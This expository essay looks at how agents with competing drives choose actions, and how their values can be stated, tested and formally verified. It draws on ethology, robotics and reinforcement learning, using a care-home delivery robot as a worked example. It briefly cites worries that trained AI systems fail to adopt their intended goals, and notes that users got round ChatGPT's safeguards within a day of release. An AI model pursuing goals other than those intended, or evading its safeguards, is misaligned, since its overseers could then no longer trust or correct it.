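# Specifying and verifying values in agents with competing drives

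## Drives, arbitration and the problem of stating values

Many agents, natural and artificial, have more than one goal. An animal has to eat, stay safe and find company, sometimes all within the same hour. A mobile robot has to keep its battery charged, do its work and avoid hitting people. In such agents, several drives compete for control of one body. A drive is a process inside the agent that pushes for one kind of outcome, with a strength that varies over time. Hunger, the standard example, pushes an animal towards eating, strongly before a meal and weakly after one.

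Researchers call the resulting problem action selection. Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007), in *Modelling natural action selection*, define it as resolving conflicts between competing behavioural alternatives, or deciding "what to do next". A chess program has one aim, so it can rank its moves by how well they serve that aim. A thirsty animal that sees water beside a predator has a harder problem, because neither thirst nor fear determines how much danger a drink is worth.

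The set point is the level at which a need counts as satisfied, and the deficit is how far the need is from that level. A cue is something the agent perceives that makes acting on a drive possible or urgent. Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, simulates small artificial animals with two needs, energy and social contact, whose set points are 0.7 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. An animal whose energy has dropped to 0.3 therefore has an energy deficit of 0.4, and food within its field of view is a cue. The deficit and cue together determine the drive's salience, which is how strongly it competes with other drives at that moment. The arbiter is whatever decides which drive, or mixture of drives, determines the next action. In Khan's model, the arbiter simply selects the drive with the highest salience.

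Different fields use the word "drive" differently. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, use it for a single number, the distance of the animal's whole internal state from all its set points at once, and define the reward of an outcome as the amount by which it reduces that distance. In the sense defined above, each need has its own drive, and whether the drives can be combined into one number is a separate question. Not every drive reflects a bodily shortage. *A Bio-inspired Motivational Decision Making System for Social Robots* gives curiosity as a motivation with no obvious physiological shortage behind it. The designer or modeller has to decide what counts as a deficit for such a drive.

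### A delivery robot with three drives

Take a robot that carries meals, linen and medicines around a care home. It has three drives: to charge its battery, deliver its load, and keep clear of people. A resident is standing right beside it, the corridor ahead is mostly open, and the charger is some way off.

| Drive | Deficit | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| Charge | Battery 0.6 below its set point | Charger, 0.5 |
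| Deliver | Deliveries 0.5 short of the set point | Open corridor, 0.8 |
| Keep clear of people | Danger to people 0.4, where the set point is none | Proximity of a person, 0.9 |

What the robot does depends on how the arbiter uses these six numbers. If the arbiter goes by deficits alone, the robot heads for the charger. If it goes by cues alone, the robot backs away from the resident. If it multiplies each deficit by its cue, the products are 0.30 for charging, 0.40 for delivering and 0.36 for keeping clear, so the robot sets off down the corridor to make its delivery. All three rules depend on someone's earlier choice to put battery charge, late deliveries and danger to people on one scale, called a common currency. Without that scale, comparing 0.6 for battery charge with 0.4 for danger would be meaningless.

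A robot with the same wheels and the same job could instead maximise a single score. Its engineers might award 1 point for each delivery, subtract 100 for each fast pass close to a person, and subtract 20 each time the battery runs flat. The robot calculates the expected total for every available plan and carries out the plan with the highest. It also goes to the charger, but only because a flat battery would lose it points. The score is a unified objective, meaning one function that ranks all outcomes and that the agent's choices maximise. This is the usual picture of a rational agent in economics and in much of AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) recounts a family of theorems showing that any set of preferences obeying certain axioms of rationality can be written as such a function. The paper argues that neither people nor well-designed AI systems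 need to fit this picture.

### Where an inspector would look

Suppose an inspector asks what each robot values. For the single-score robot, the obvious place to look is the score. The inspector may dislike how it trades one fast pass against a hundred deliveries, or notice that it omits something, such as noise at night. Either complaint can be directed at the score.

This holds for a robot that computes its score while it plans. But if the engineers used the score only to train a neural network, the score is only in the training code, and the network may have learned something different. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) list among the central worries about advanced AI that a system can fail to adopt its goals as intended even when its designers specified them correctly. So for trained systems, a unified objective may give the inspector only a starting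 point.

There are several ways to start stating the values of the robot with drives. Its set points specify how much battery charge is enough and how much danger is acceptable. Its salience rules specify how steeply each drive responds as things get worse, and its arbiter determines which drives give way to which. One could also judge by the robot's behavior alone over a month, or ask the designers what each drive was for.

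These candidates can give different answers about whether a robot's values have changed. Suppose an engineer leaves all three drives alone and changes only the arbiter, from multiplying deficits by cues to comparing deficits. In the state in the table, the robot now goes to charge instead of delivering. Anyone who locates the values in the drives must say they have not changed, while anyone who locates them in the arbiter or in the conduct must say they have. Both have the facts right but differ over what the word "values" refers to, and until they settle that, they cannot agree on whether the robot still meets its brief.

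The arbiter may also be hard to find. In the delivery robot it is a few lines of code, but Prescott and colleagues consider it plausible that an animal can flip from one pattern of behaviour to another "without some identifiable internal 'switch' being thrown". On the other hand, they note that modular design has benefits that favour the evolution of specialised selection machinery, and they report a growing consensus that the basal ganglia, a group of linked structures deep in the vertebrate brain, serve this role. They also caution, citing Seth's work on simulated foragers, that the categories an observer uses to sort behaviour may not correspond to anything in the mechanism that produces it.

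A forum post, *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, treats the same difficulty comically. In it, a robot asks various thinkers to explain its goals. The economist Robin Hanson tells it that it contains several agents, including one that wants to minimise blue and another that wants to minimise yellow, and that they might compromise by alternating days. Anna Salamon tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and that it needs techniques to stay focused. The post grants each account some truth but traces the problem to people calling the machine a "blue-minimizing robot" in the first place. Saying "the delivery robot values safety" could mislead in the same way, since it may describe a habit of the observer more than any part of the robot.

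### Stating, testing and guaranteeing

Even with the reference of "values" settled, an overseer has three separate jobs.

Stating a target means writing a specification, a statement of what the agent should value or do that is precise enough to check. "Keep residents safe" is too vague, because two people watching the same run could disagree about whether the robot complied. A rule that can be checked is "Whenever danger to people exceeds 0.3, the keep-clear drive has control." This rule also determines which drive yields, as almost any specification for an agent with competing drives must.

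Testing means running the agent and observing what it does. In the state shown in the table, danger is 0.4, so the keep-clear drive should have control. The arbiter that multiplies deficits by cues fails the test because it gives control to the delivery drive. The arbiter that uses only cues passes, but if the proximity cue drops from 0.9 to 0.7 and nothing else changes, the corridor cue, at 0.8, becomes the largest. The robot then keeps driving and violates the specification it had just met.

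Guaranteeing a specification means showing that no state violates it. Suppose the engineers add an override that hands control to the keep-clear drive whenever the danger reading exceeds 0.3. Anyone who reads the code can confirm, without running the robot, that the specification holds for every combination of readings. But the guarantee covers only the readings, so if the sensor reports 0.2 when the true danger is 0.4, the override does not trigger.

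That dependence on an assumption is typical. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report from a workshop of some thirty specialists, notes that nearly all verification, whether by test or by proof, needs a specification first, and that many specifications state both what the system assumes and what it guarantees in return. One of its case studies, on a robotic arm for catching space debris, shows how such assumptions can fail. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware.

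Tests alone leave another gap because they cannot guarantee how an agent will behave in untested conditions. If the delivery robot makes 1,000 trips without hitting anyone, we can be 95 per cent confident that its collision rate is below about 3 in 1,000, but only if later trips resemble the tested ones. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months and whose safeguards users got round within a day of release. For a guarantee, they ask for three components: a specification, a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

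The published work closest to the delivery robot example shows how much depends on exactly what is proved. In *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance*, Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2016) modelled a household robot on a seven-by-seven grid. The robot had to serve a person with memory loss within a time limit, recharge when its battery ran low, and avoid collisions. Each of the sixty specifications paired a top speed, from 1 to 6, with a maximum service time, from 1 to 10 cycles. A model checker, a program that exhaustively explores a model's possible states, computed the probability of success under these limits. The robot could not meet the strictest pair, speed 1 and one cycle. When it started with more than 5 units of battery, several looser pairs gave an acceptable probability of success, and Morse and colleagues preferred the slowest of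 these, speed 2 and six cycles, for safety.

They caution that the probabilities are only as accurate as the model of the person's wandering. More important for an agent with drives, the model checker chose the robot's best available action at every step, so the figures give what some controller could achieve in that house. A real robot whose arbiter chooses badly can fall short of them. Assessing the arbiter requires including it in the model. Researchers did this for the Care-O-bot, a robot butler in a sensor-equipped house at the University of Hertfordshire, by applying model checking to the rules it uses to decide what to do. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* also describes this work.

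### Drives, teams and users

Competing drives are easy to confuse with conflict within a team. Three delivery robots can split up, so that one charges while another delivers and the third waits for a resident to pass. A single robot cannot be at the charger and in the dining room at once, so it needs an arbiter. Terminology sometimes makes the difference hard to see. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions a design built from independent "sub-agents", each learning to serve one need, which compete when the agent must act. These sub-agents share one body and one action, so they are drives by the definition above.

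Prescott and colleagues describe a model of the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* in which a colony with no central arbiter reliably settles on one new nest, probably a good one. The colony selects an action much as a single animal does, but each ant also controls its own body and selects its own actions. An overseer of such a group therefore has to consider the values of its members as well as those of the whole.

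The other conflict is between the people an agent serves. For example, a nurse wants the medicines now, while a resident wants the corridor quiet until nine. This disagreement arises outside the robot, so the single-score robot faces it just as much as the robot with drives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues treat alignment with one person and alignment with many as separate problems, and they criticise the habit of simply adding up everyone's preferences in the second. Ranking the two requests fairly is also a separate problem from arbitrating between drives, such as deciding when the robot should stop and charge, and solving either one leaves the other unsolved.

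### Animals, machines and language models

*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* traces the question of how animals choose between competing needs to Aristotle, who wondered whether a person equally hungry and thirsty would stay stuck between food and water. Later philosophers replaced the person with a donkey, known as Buridan's ass. Neuroscientists have since mapped many of the circuits behind single needs. How the brain coordinates them is much less clear, according to *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026), a review of one brain region that seems to help balance feeding, anxiety and social contact.

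Engineers build drives into robots and can inspect them directly. Some designers of brain-like AI also build in drives. For example, *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) describes a component called the Arbiter, which picks the action with the highest "overall drive".

Whether language models have competing drives is contested. Developers train them on several aims at once, such as finishing the task, following rules of conduct and refusing dangerous requests. These aims can conflict, but that does not by itself give a model drives. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses one such conflict, between an action that completes a task and an action that observes a rule, using only the share of an agent's copies that take the task action in each situation. That share could be the same whether each copy contained two competing processes or a single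 lookup table.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, argues that today's language-model agents get their objectives, retries and stopping rules from the software around them, so an internal drive would have to be added. His experiment shows that something like a drive can arise in a very simple system. A controller with twenty parameters and no stated goal came to keep a simulated body near food because controllers that did so lasted longer and left more copies. He did not connect it to a language model. By contrast, *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) holds that all cognitive agents start out with involuntary drives, including processing efficiency and memory optimisation. This claim is conceptual and weak for present purposes, because a pressure towards efficiency in how engineers build a system need not be a process inside it whose strength rises and falls.

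Some behaviour does seem to have more than one influence. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025), researchers assigned characters to agents running on Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. An agent cast as chaotic, evil and in a hurry heard desperate sobs and chose to report the abuse to higher authorities. It cited urgency, which fits its assigned motive, but reporting abuse hardly suits an evil character. The researchers suspect the model's safety training influenced the choice. Two influences on one action are not enough to show that a model has two drives. Stronger evidence would be a quantity inside the model that grows while an aim is unmet, falls once the aim is met, and changes what the model does when an experimenter raises or lowers it.

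## How competing drives produce one action

An arbiter turns the strengths of several competing drives into one action. Researchers have built arbiters as ranked lists, networks, voting schemes and learning algorithms. Some designs keep the priorities in a list that anyone can read, but others spread them across hundreds of weights, and the only practical way to find out what those agents will do is to run them.

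### Tanks and hierarchies

Ethologists, who study how animals behave in natural settings, proposed some of the earliest models. Konrad Lorenz pictured each instinctive action as a tank of liquid that fills while the animal is not performing the action. A spring holds the outlet valve shut, and a suitable stimulus pulls against the spring. When the pressure and the pull together are strong enough, the valve opens and the action runs until the tank drains. Egg-rolling in the greylag goose is a standard example of an instinctive action. The goose hooks a stray egg with her bill and pulls it back into the nest, and according to *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* she makes the same movements every time.

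Each tank holds readiness for an action, which is different from a bodily need. Lecture slides from MIT (2013) illustrate this with ducks that feed by upending, tail in the air and head under water. A well-fed duck that has had no chance to upend will do so when it can, so predicting its behaviour from hunger alone would be wrong. The tank also models only one action at a time. Lorenz thought animals evolved a head partly to limit behaviour to a single motor pattern, but the model doesn't specify which valve opens when two are ready.

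Niko Tinbergen arranged instincts in a hierarchy. In spring, a male stickleback's reproductive centre becomes active and excites the centres below it, which control fighting, nest-building, mating and care of the young. Each stays blocked until a particular stimulus removes the block. A rival's red belly unblocks fighting, and the fighting centre then inhibits its neighbours. A reader can work out from Tinbergen's diagram which actions a given season and stimulus make possible, but the diagram does not cover changes in strength over time. According to the MIT slides, Lorenz's tank describes inertia, such as fear that outlasts the danger, but Tinbergen's diagram does not.

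Neither model was ready to run on a computer. In *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, Humphrys (1996) remarks that models from ethology are typically not detailed enough to specify an algorithm, and that those that do become algorithms need a lot of hand-tuning.

### Multiplying deficits by cues

The simplest numerical arbiter compares deficits. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) has needs for drink, food and play, and whichever need is furthest from its set point becomes its motivation. Such a robot can stay motivated to drink even where there is nothing to drink. Mini, the social robot in *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, acts only when it has a considerable deficit and perceives the stimulus it needs, such as broccoli for eating or darkness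 for sleeping.

Multiplying each deficit by its cue turns this gate into a sliding scale. Under this rule, the delivery robot went down the corridor because delivering scored 0.40, against 0.36 for keeping clear and 0.30 for charging. If the engineers added the two numbers instead, roughly as pressure and pull add up in Lorenz's tank, delivering and keeping clear would tie at 1.3, with charging at 1.1.

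If the robot cannot perceive a charger, its charging cue is 0. Multiplying the drive to charge by that cue also gives 0, so the robot has no motivation to look for a charger, however low its battery is. If the engineers anticipate this problem, they can fix it by letting a remembered charger count as a weak cue.

This design sets priorities through the common currency, and no line of code ranks danger above or below delivery. Doubling the danger scale, for example, would raise the strength of the keep-clear drive from 0.36 to 0.72. A single choice is still easy to predict, because it takes three multiplications. A reader can also calculate where the choice changes. With everything else fixed, charging takes over once the battery deficit passes 0.8, and keeping clear takes over once danger passes about 0.44.

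### Ranked drives with trigger levels

In the roboticist Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, the designer sets the priorities directly. *The Basal Ganglia* (Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney, 1999) describes the architecture as a stack of layers, each of which links its own sensors to its own motor commands. A higher layer can block a lower layer's output and substitute its own, but a lower layer cannot interrupt a higher one. This gives fast reactions and a clear order of precedence. However, the designer has to fix the order in advance, and a good order gets harder to find as the number of layers increases.

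Joanna Bryson's POSH (parallel-rooted, ordered, slip-stack hierarchical) plans keep the ranking but add conditions. On every cycle, the arbiter goes down a list of drives and stops at the first one whose trigger condition holds. Each drive has its own small plan, which is another ranked list, and the robot carries out one brief step of it before the arbiter returns to the top. A drive can also habituate, dropping out for a few cycles after it runs so that lower drives get a turn. *Action Selection, Control State and Reactive, Behavior-Based AI* (1996), a web page on the same approach, describes the principle as separating when a behaviour should run from how it runs. A reader can therefore learn the priorities from the plan without reading the code for steering and gripping.

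Suppose the delivery robot ranks its drives in the order keep clear, charge, deliver, and each drive triggers when its deficit reaches 0.5. Danger is 0.4, so the keep-clear drive does not trigger. The battery deficit is 0.6 and the delivery deficit is 0.5, so both of those drives trigger. Charging ranks higher than delivery, so the robot heads for the charger.

A reader could make that prediction in seconds, but would get it wrong from the ranking alone, because the ranking puts keeping clear first and the robot went to charge. The robot's priorities also depend partly on the trigger levels. If the engineers lowered the trigger for danger to 0.4, the robot would respond to the resident with the same ranking.

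Trigger levels can also be hard to set. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* describes a simulated animal with poor eyesight that often perceives predators where there are none. If it reacted to every alarm, it rarely mated, and if it reacted to too few, it died young. Bryson tried random values for six thresholds in 4,400 trials. A linear regression on the results was useless because the thresholds' effects were neither linear nor independent, so she retested the best few combinations and kept the best one, which improved the animal's average performance by 25 per cent. Each decision in the finished plan is easy to read, but the plan's balance between mating and caution over the animal's lifetime was found by search.

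### Spreading activation

Pattie Maes, another roboticist, proposed a network of behaviours with no ranking. Each node is a behaviour that lists the conditions it needs and the effects it brings about. The current situation adds energy to behaviours whose conditions hold, and the agent's goals add energy to behaviours whose effects would satisfy those goals.

The behaviours then pass energy to one another. In a delivery robot, "hand over the meal" requires the robot to be in the dining room. While that condition is false, the behaviour sends energy back to "drive down the corridor", which would make it true. A behaviour that can run sends energy forward to those it would make possible, and behaviours that would undo each other's conditions reduce each other's energy. Among the behaviours that can run and whose energy exceeds a threshold, the arbiter picks the one with the most energy. If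 no behaviour qualifies, the arbiter lowers the threshold and the energy spreads again.

A designer can set how much energy the goals supply, but how much reaches an action also depends on the links it passes through. Adding a route to the charger could therefore change how often the robot delivers. Even with the full diagram, a reader would have to simulate the flow of energy to predict which action the robot will choose.

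Toby Tyrrell tested Maes's network in a demanding simulated world and described its deficiencies in *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection* (1994). Bryson mentions one of them, that the network does not favour actions that satisfy a need, such as eating, over actions that only lead up to it, such as walking towards food. Her own first plan for the same world consisted only of pursuing mates. The animal lived for less than half a day on average but still outscored Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network.

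### Adding up votes

All the arbiters so far pick one winning drive and ignore the others when choosing an action, which can waste opportunities. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, gives the example of an animal with the best food to its west and average food next to average water to its east. If hunger wins, the animal goes west. But if it is also thirsty, going east may be better because it can both eat and drink there.

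Tyrrell's solution, a "free-flow hierarchy", extends a robot controller by Rosenblatt and Payton. Activation flows from the drives at the top to the actions at the bottom, and the arbiter chooses only at the bottom. Each action receives support from every drive, weighted by the drive's strength, and the arbiter picks the action with the most support.

For the delivery robot, each drive's weight can be its deficit multiplied by its cue. The keep-clear drive partly supports going to the charger because that route leads away from the resident. The other two drives slightly support waiting because a short wait hinders them only a little.

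| Drive | Weight | Go to charger | Take corridor | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Deliver | 0.40 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Keep clear | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.444** | **0.40** | **0.54** |

With the same drives and readings, the robot charges under the ranked list, delivers under the products, and waits under the votes. Voting also makes it hard to apply the rule that the keep-clear drive must have control whenever danger exceeds 0.3. That drive favours waiting most, but the other two drives supplied 0.18 of waiting's winning total of 0.54, so it is unclear whether any drive has control. The engineers would have to rewrite the rule in terms of actions.

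The chosen action depends on how the votes are combined as well as on the votes themselves. Tyrrell found that simple addition worked significantly worse than a rule based on the largest support for an action and the strongest opposition to it. If the delivery robot counted only the largest weighted vote for each action, taking the corridor would score 0.40 and waiting would score 0.36, so the robot would set off past the resident.

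A free-flow hierarchy stores its priorities in its weights. With three drives and three actions, a reader can check those priorities on paper. Tyrrell's network for his simulated animal had 339 nodes and 264 weights. Most of the weights were plus or minus 1, but the other 75 took 37 different values, and few people could predict a close decision without a computer.

### A ranked plan against a voting network

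Bryson compared her ranked plans with Tyrrell's network in the world he had built. The agent is a small male animal that must find food and water, escape two kinds of predator, avoid hazards such as cliffs, keep clean, sleep in its den and find mates. Its senses are unreliable beyond its immediate surroundings. The score is the number of times it mates in a lifetime, which depends heavily on staying alive. Tyrrell had already tested several other mechanisms there, including Lorenz's and Maes's, and regarded his own as nearly optimal.

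Bryson ran a standard version of the world and three variants. The first variant changes what the animal can see, the second worsens its sense of location, and the third makes its movements less reliable and changes how much energy they use. Bryson also ran all four versions with much less food.

| World | Ranked plan | Voting network | Ranked plan, scarce food | Voting network, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
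| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1 | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2 | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Variant 3 | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, the plan did better than the network in three worlds and worse in one, and its overall lead was not statistically significant. With scarce food, the plan led by a large margin except in the third variant, where the network won again. Bryson had found that this variant mainly lowered the penalty for activities such as running and mating. She adjusted her plan in response, partly by removing its only compromise between needs, but it still lost there.

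The scores also need qualifying because Bryson knew the figure she had to beat and kept revising her plan until it beat that figure, as she partly acknowledges. However, she used Tyrrell's own code for the network, so she cannot have weakened the network by implementing it badly.

The sizes of the two designs may matter more than their scores to someone who has to inspect the agent. The plan had 26 thresholds, only six of which departed from four standard values, and Bryson estimates that it was about a tenth as complex as the network. A person can read the plan, unlike most of the network, and it did roughly as well in this world despite giving up nearly all compromise between drives. This is evidence against the assumption that an agent with many needs has to weigh all of them at every step.

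### A central selector in the brain

Animals have no designer, but Redgrave and colleagues proposed that vertebrates still have a specialised arbiter, located in the basal ganglia. They began with the number of connections the brain would need. If each of *n* competing systems inhibits every other directly, it needs *n*(*n* − 1) connections. A central selector needs only 2*n*, one in and one out for each system. With ten systems, that is 90 connections versus 20, and an eleventh system would add 20 versus two.

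In their model, the systems for feeding, fleeing and so on each have a direct connection to the muscles, and the basal ganglia block all these connections with constant inhibition. Each system also sends the basal ganglia a copy of its command. The signal's overall intensity represents its salience, and the pattern of activity within it carries the content of the command. The basal ganglia can therefore compare signals from different systems on a single scale. Circuits inside the basal ganglia let the strongest signal suppress the others, and the output then lifts the inhibition from the winner's connection while keeping or increasing it on the rest. Feedback may also strengthen the winning signal, which helps prevent dithering.

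When experimenters injected rats with a drug that suppresses part of the basal ganglia's output, the animals seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers, and bit it if they could. They did not get used to repeated touches. This fits the idea that the output constantly inhibits actions the animal has not selected. It is weaker evidence that the basal ganglia also compare the strengths of competing drives, because suppressing the output could have the same effect even if another part of the brain decided which actions to release.

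Redgrave and colleagues do not specify how particular inputs gain priority in the model. They suggest that evolution set the relative strengths for the species and that learning adjusts them in the individual. So even with a complete wiring diagram of the selector, a reader could not predict whether a thirsty rat will drink near a cat. The reader would also need to know the strength of each incoming signal and what in the rat's past has changed it. Redgrave and colleagues also accept that selection happens outside the basal ganglia as well.

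### Learned drives

Engineers can also let the agent learn how strong each drive should be. In Q-learning, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the agent estimates a Q-value for each action in each situation. The Q-value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and chooses well afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Humphrys gave each drive its own reward and Q-values, and then asked how the agent should choose one action when different drives have different best actions.

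The obvious rule is to follow the drive with the highest Q-value. W-learning, which Humphrys (1995) introduced in *W-learning*, instead follows the drive that would lose most if it were not followed. Suppose one drive has Q-values of 1.1 for turning left and 1 for turning right, while another has 0 and 0.9. Under the highest-Q-value rule, the agent turns left and the two drives get a total of 1.1. Under W-learning, it turns right and they get 1.9, because the first drive loses only 0.1 by turning right, while the second would have lost 0.9 by turning left. In the basic version, each drive learns its likely losses from experience. In the negotiated version, the drives compare Q-values directly at every step until no other drive has a bigger loss than the current leader had.

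Humphrys tested these rules on a simulated house robot that vacuums dirt, puts out fires, watches strangers, stays out of the family's way and returns to its plug. The robot's overall score rose by 5 points for putting out a fire, 1 for picking up dirt and 0.1 for reaching the plug, and fell for such things as leaving a fire burning.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner trained on the overall score | 6.285 |
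| Hand-written strict ranking (fire, then people, then dirt) | 8.612 |
| Five learned drives and a learned switch | 13.641 |
| W-learning, each drive sensing only its own inputs | 13.446 |
| W-learning, each drive sensing everything | 14.871 |
| Highest Q-value wins | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | 18.212 |

The single learner had the hard task of approximating 10.8 million combinations of situation and action with small neural networks, and it scored lower than even the hand-written program. The last four methods in the table also had the advantage of a genetic algorithm, which breeds new candidates from the best of each generation. It chose the size of each drive's reward, using the overall score to judge candidates. The gap between 6.285 and 18.212 therefore reflects a good deal of extra searching as well as the benefit of separate drives.

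The size of a drive's reward can be a misleading guide to its priority. In the best robot whose drives negotiated, the fire drive had a reward of 0.34 and the dirt drive 0.87, although a fire is worth five times as much as a piece of dirt in the overall score. In the best robot that went by the highest Q-value, the fire drive had 1.00 and the dirt drive 0.93. The two searches had the same aim but produced opposite orderings, because a reward's effect depends on the rule that settles the competition and on the other drives. Humphrys concedes that the learned solutions are "difficult to visualise or translate into a concise set of instructions".

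Humphrys's ranking of methods did not carry over to a physical robot. In *Behavior Coordination for a Mobile Visuo-Motor System in an Augmented Real-World Environment*, Surmeli and Gross (2002) had a miniature robot avoid obstacles, seek out blue patches and stay off red ones. A single learner scored 6.6 (standard deviation 4.3), against 2.3 (3.4) for negotiated W-learning and 1.9 (3.1) for a rule that adds up the drives' Q-values, so results varied a lot between runs. Surmeli and Gross think the single learner did best because it could plan sequences that served several tasks and account for what it took to move between them, while W-learning used only the current situation and kept the same weights everywhere. With only three tasks, the single learner could also handle the whole problem, unlike Humphrys's.

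### One learner per need

Adding up Q-values is the learned counterpart of voting. Each drive assigns a Q-value to every action, and the arbiter takes the action with the highest sum. Humphrys described this rule in 1996 but did not test it. Russell and Zimdars, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show that it finds the best overall behaviour if each drive uses Sarsa, a method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next. It does not with ordinary Q-learning, because each drive's estimates assume that this drive will choose every later action. A charge drive's Q-values may then understate the harm of waiting at a junction, because they wrongly assume that the robot will go straight to the charger afterwards.

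Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared a modular agent with a single learner. Both moved around a grid containing four resources, and had four internal levels that started at 0.5, had set points of 5 and dropped by 0.004 at every step. Each agent saw only the nine squares around it and had a single run of 30,000 steps in which to learn. The single learner received one reward for reducing its overall distance from the four set points. The modular agent had four learners, one for each level, and acted on the sum of their Q-values. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters. The researchers chose the discount rate, which sets how much later rewards count, to suit the single learner.

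Learning agents usually need a period of random actions to discover what works. Dulberg and colleagues varied this period from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner improved as the period got longer, but the modular agent did as well as or better than the best single learners with a period of one step. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that acting on one drive also helps the modular agent explore for the others, since an agent heading for food may also come across water.

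At step 15,000, the researchers fixed one of the four levels at 20, far above any value the agents had encountered. The single learner lost control of its other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them steady. These results are averages over 50 trained copies of each agent.

The reward formula may account for part of this second result. It raises each gap between a level and its set point to the fourth power, adds the results and takes the square root. Before the change, the single learner earned a reward of 1 for closing a gap of 1 when its other needs were satisfied. With one level stuck 15 above its set point, it earns about 0.002 for closing the same gap. The modular agent still earns 1 because it calculates each need's reward separately. A single learner whose reward simply added the needs together might have coped better.

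*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), a follow-up from Dulberg's group, found the same advantages in a wider range of environments and showed that the modular agents coped well as the number of needs grew. These findings do not contradict Russell and Zimdars, whose result concerns the behaviour that learning eventually settles on. An agent with a single short life may gain more from learning quickly than it loses by settling on slightly worse behaviour.

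In the 2022 agents, all four needs had the same set point and reward formula, so the design gave them equal priority. But the agent's actions depend on Q-values from four neural networks, and nobody could work those values out by reading the design. Once the agent is running, an engineer can print each drive's Q-value for every action and see which ones made the difference when they were summed. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues use the same idea on agents trained with a single combined reward. The agent learns a separate value for each component of the reward, so its designers can trace a bad choice to the component behind it.

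## Whether the drives add up to one objective

An agent with several drives still does one thing at a time, so something has to determine how much each drive counts. Some researchers argue that the drives therefore form a single objective, with hunger, fear and curiosity as parts of one function that the agent acts to maximise. If they are right, an overseer can treat the delivery robot with three drives like the robot with a single score, by writing down the objective, looking for omissions and correcting what is wrong.

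### Reward as a shrinking distance

The most exact version comes from Keramati and Gutkin, for whom reward is any reduction in the animal's overall distance from its set points. They calculate that distance as

*D* = (*d*₁ⁿ + *d*₂ⁿ + …)^(1/*m*)

where each *d* is the deficit of one need, and *n* and *m* are constants that determine how far large deficits outweigh small ones.

The delivery robot has deficits of 0.6 for battery charge, 0.5 for deliveries and 0.4 for danger. With *n* at 4 and *m* at 2, its distance is 0.47. Reducing the battery deficit by 0.1 earns a reward of 0.079. The same improvement earns 0.041 for deliveries and 0.019 for danger. These exchange rates change with the deficits. If the battery deficit rises to 0.9, the same progress on deliveries earns only 0.022. Keramati and Gutkin point out that real needs interfere with each other in this way. Hunger inhibits sexual behaviour,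 for example, and a lack of calcium reduces an animal's appetite for phosphorus.

They also prove that an animal which maximises this reward keeps its body as stable as it can. The proof is short if time runs in steps. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step the agent has to wait. The total reward is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + γ(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + γ²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

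Every distance after the first appears twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign and an extra γ. Collecting the terms gives

*D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The animal cannot change its starting distance, so it can get more reward only by making the later distances smaller. The result depends on discounting. If γ were 1, all but the first and last distances would cancel out, and an animal that nearly starved before recovering would get as much reward as one that ate straight away.

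In the model, then, an animal with many drives has a single objective. But Keramati and Gutkin assume from the start that hunger and cold can go into the same sum. They suggest that evolution determined the set points and the two constants, which an engineer would have to choose for a robot.

### Dividing time and minimising cost

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that the brain has to weigh all considerations against each other because it has to choose an action. Someone deciding between the couch and the gym, for example, will end up doing one or the other. Byrnes regards a single reward signal as one way to do this weighing and knows of no other way that makes sense.

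Byrnes argues that diminishing returns keep an agent with one reward from pursuing one thing obsessively, in reply to people who object that it would. Suppose an agent has 12 hours to divide between eating and company, and its reward is twice the logarithm of the hours spent eating plus the logarithm of the hours spent in company. Its reward is highest with 8 hours of eating and 4 of company. If it instead received a flat 2 points per hour for eating and 1 for company, it would eat for all 12 hours. So seeing an agent divide its time among several activities does not show that it has several objectives.

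This answers the objection well, but it does not show that a single reward is the only option. Bryson's ranked plans check the drives in order and stop at the first one whose trigger condition holds, so they never compare the amount of hunger with the amount of fear. Bryson did tune the trigger levels to raise one number, the animal's lifetime matings, and Byrnes could point to this in reply. But Bryson used that number only to search for good trigger levels, and the animal does not use it to choose what to do.

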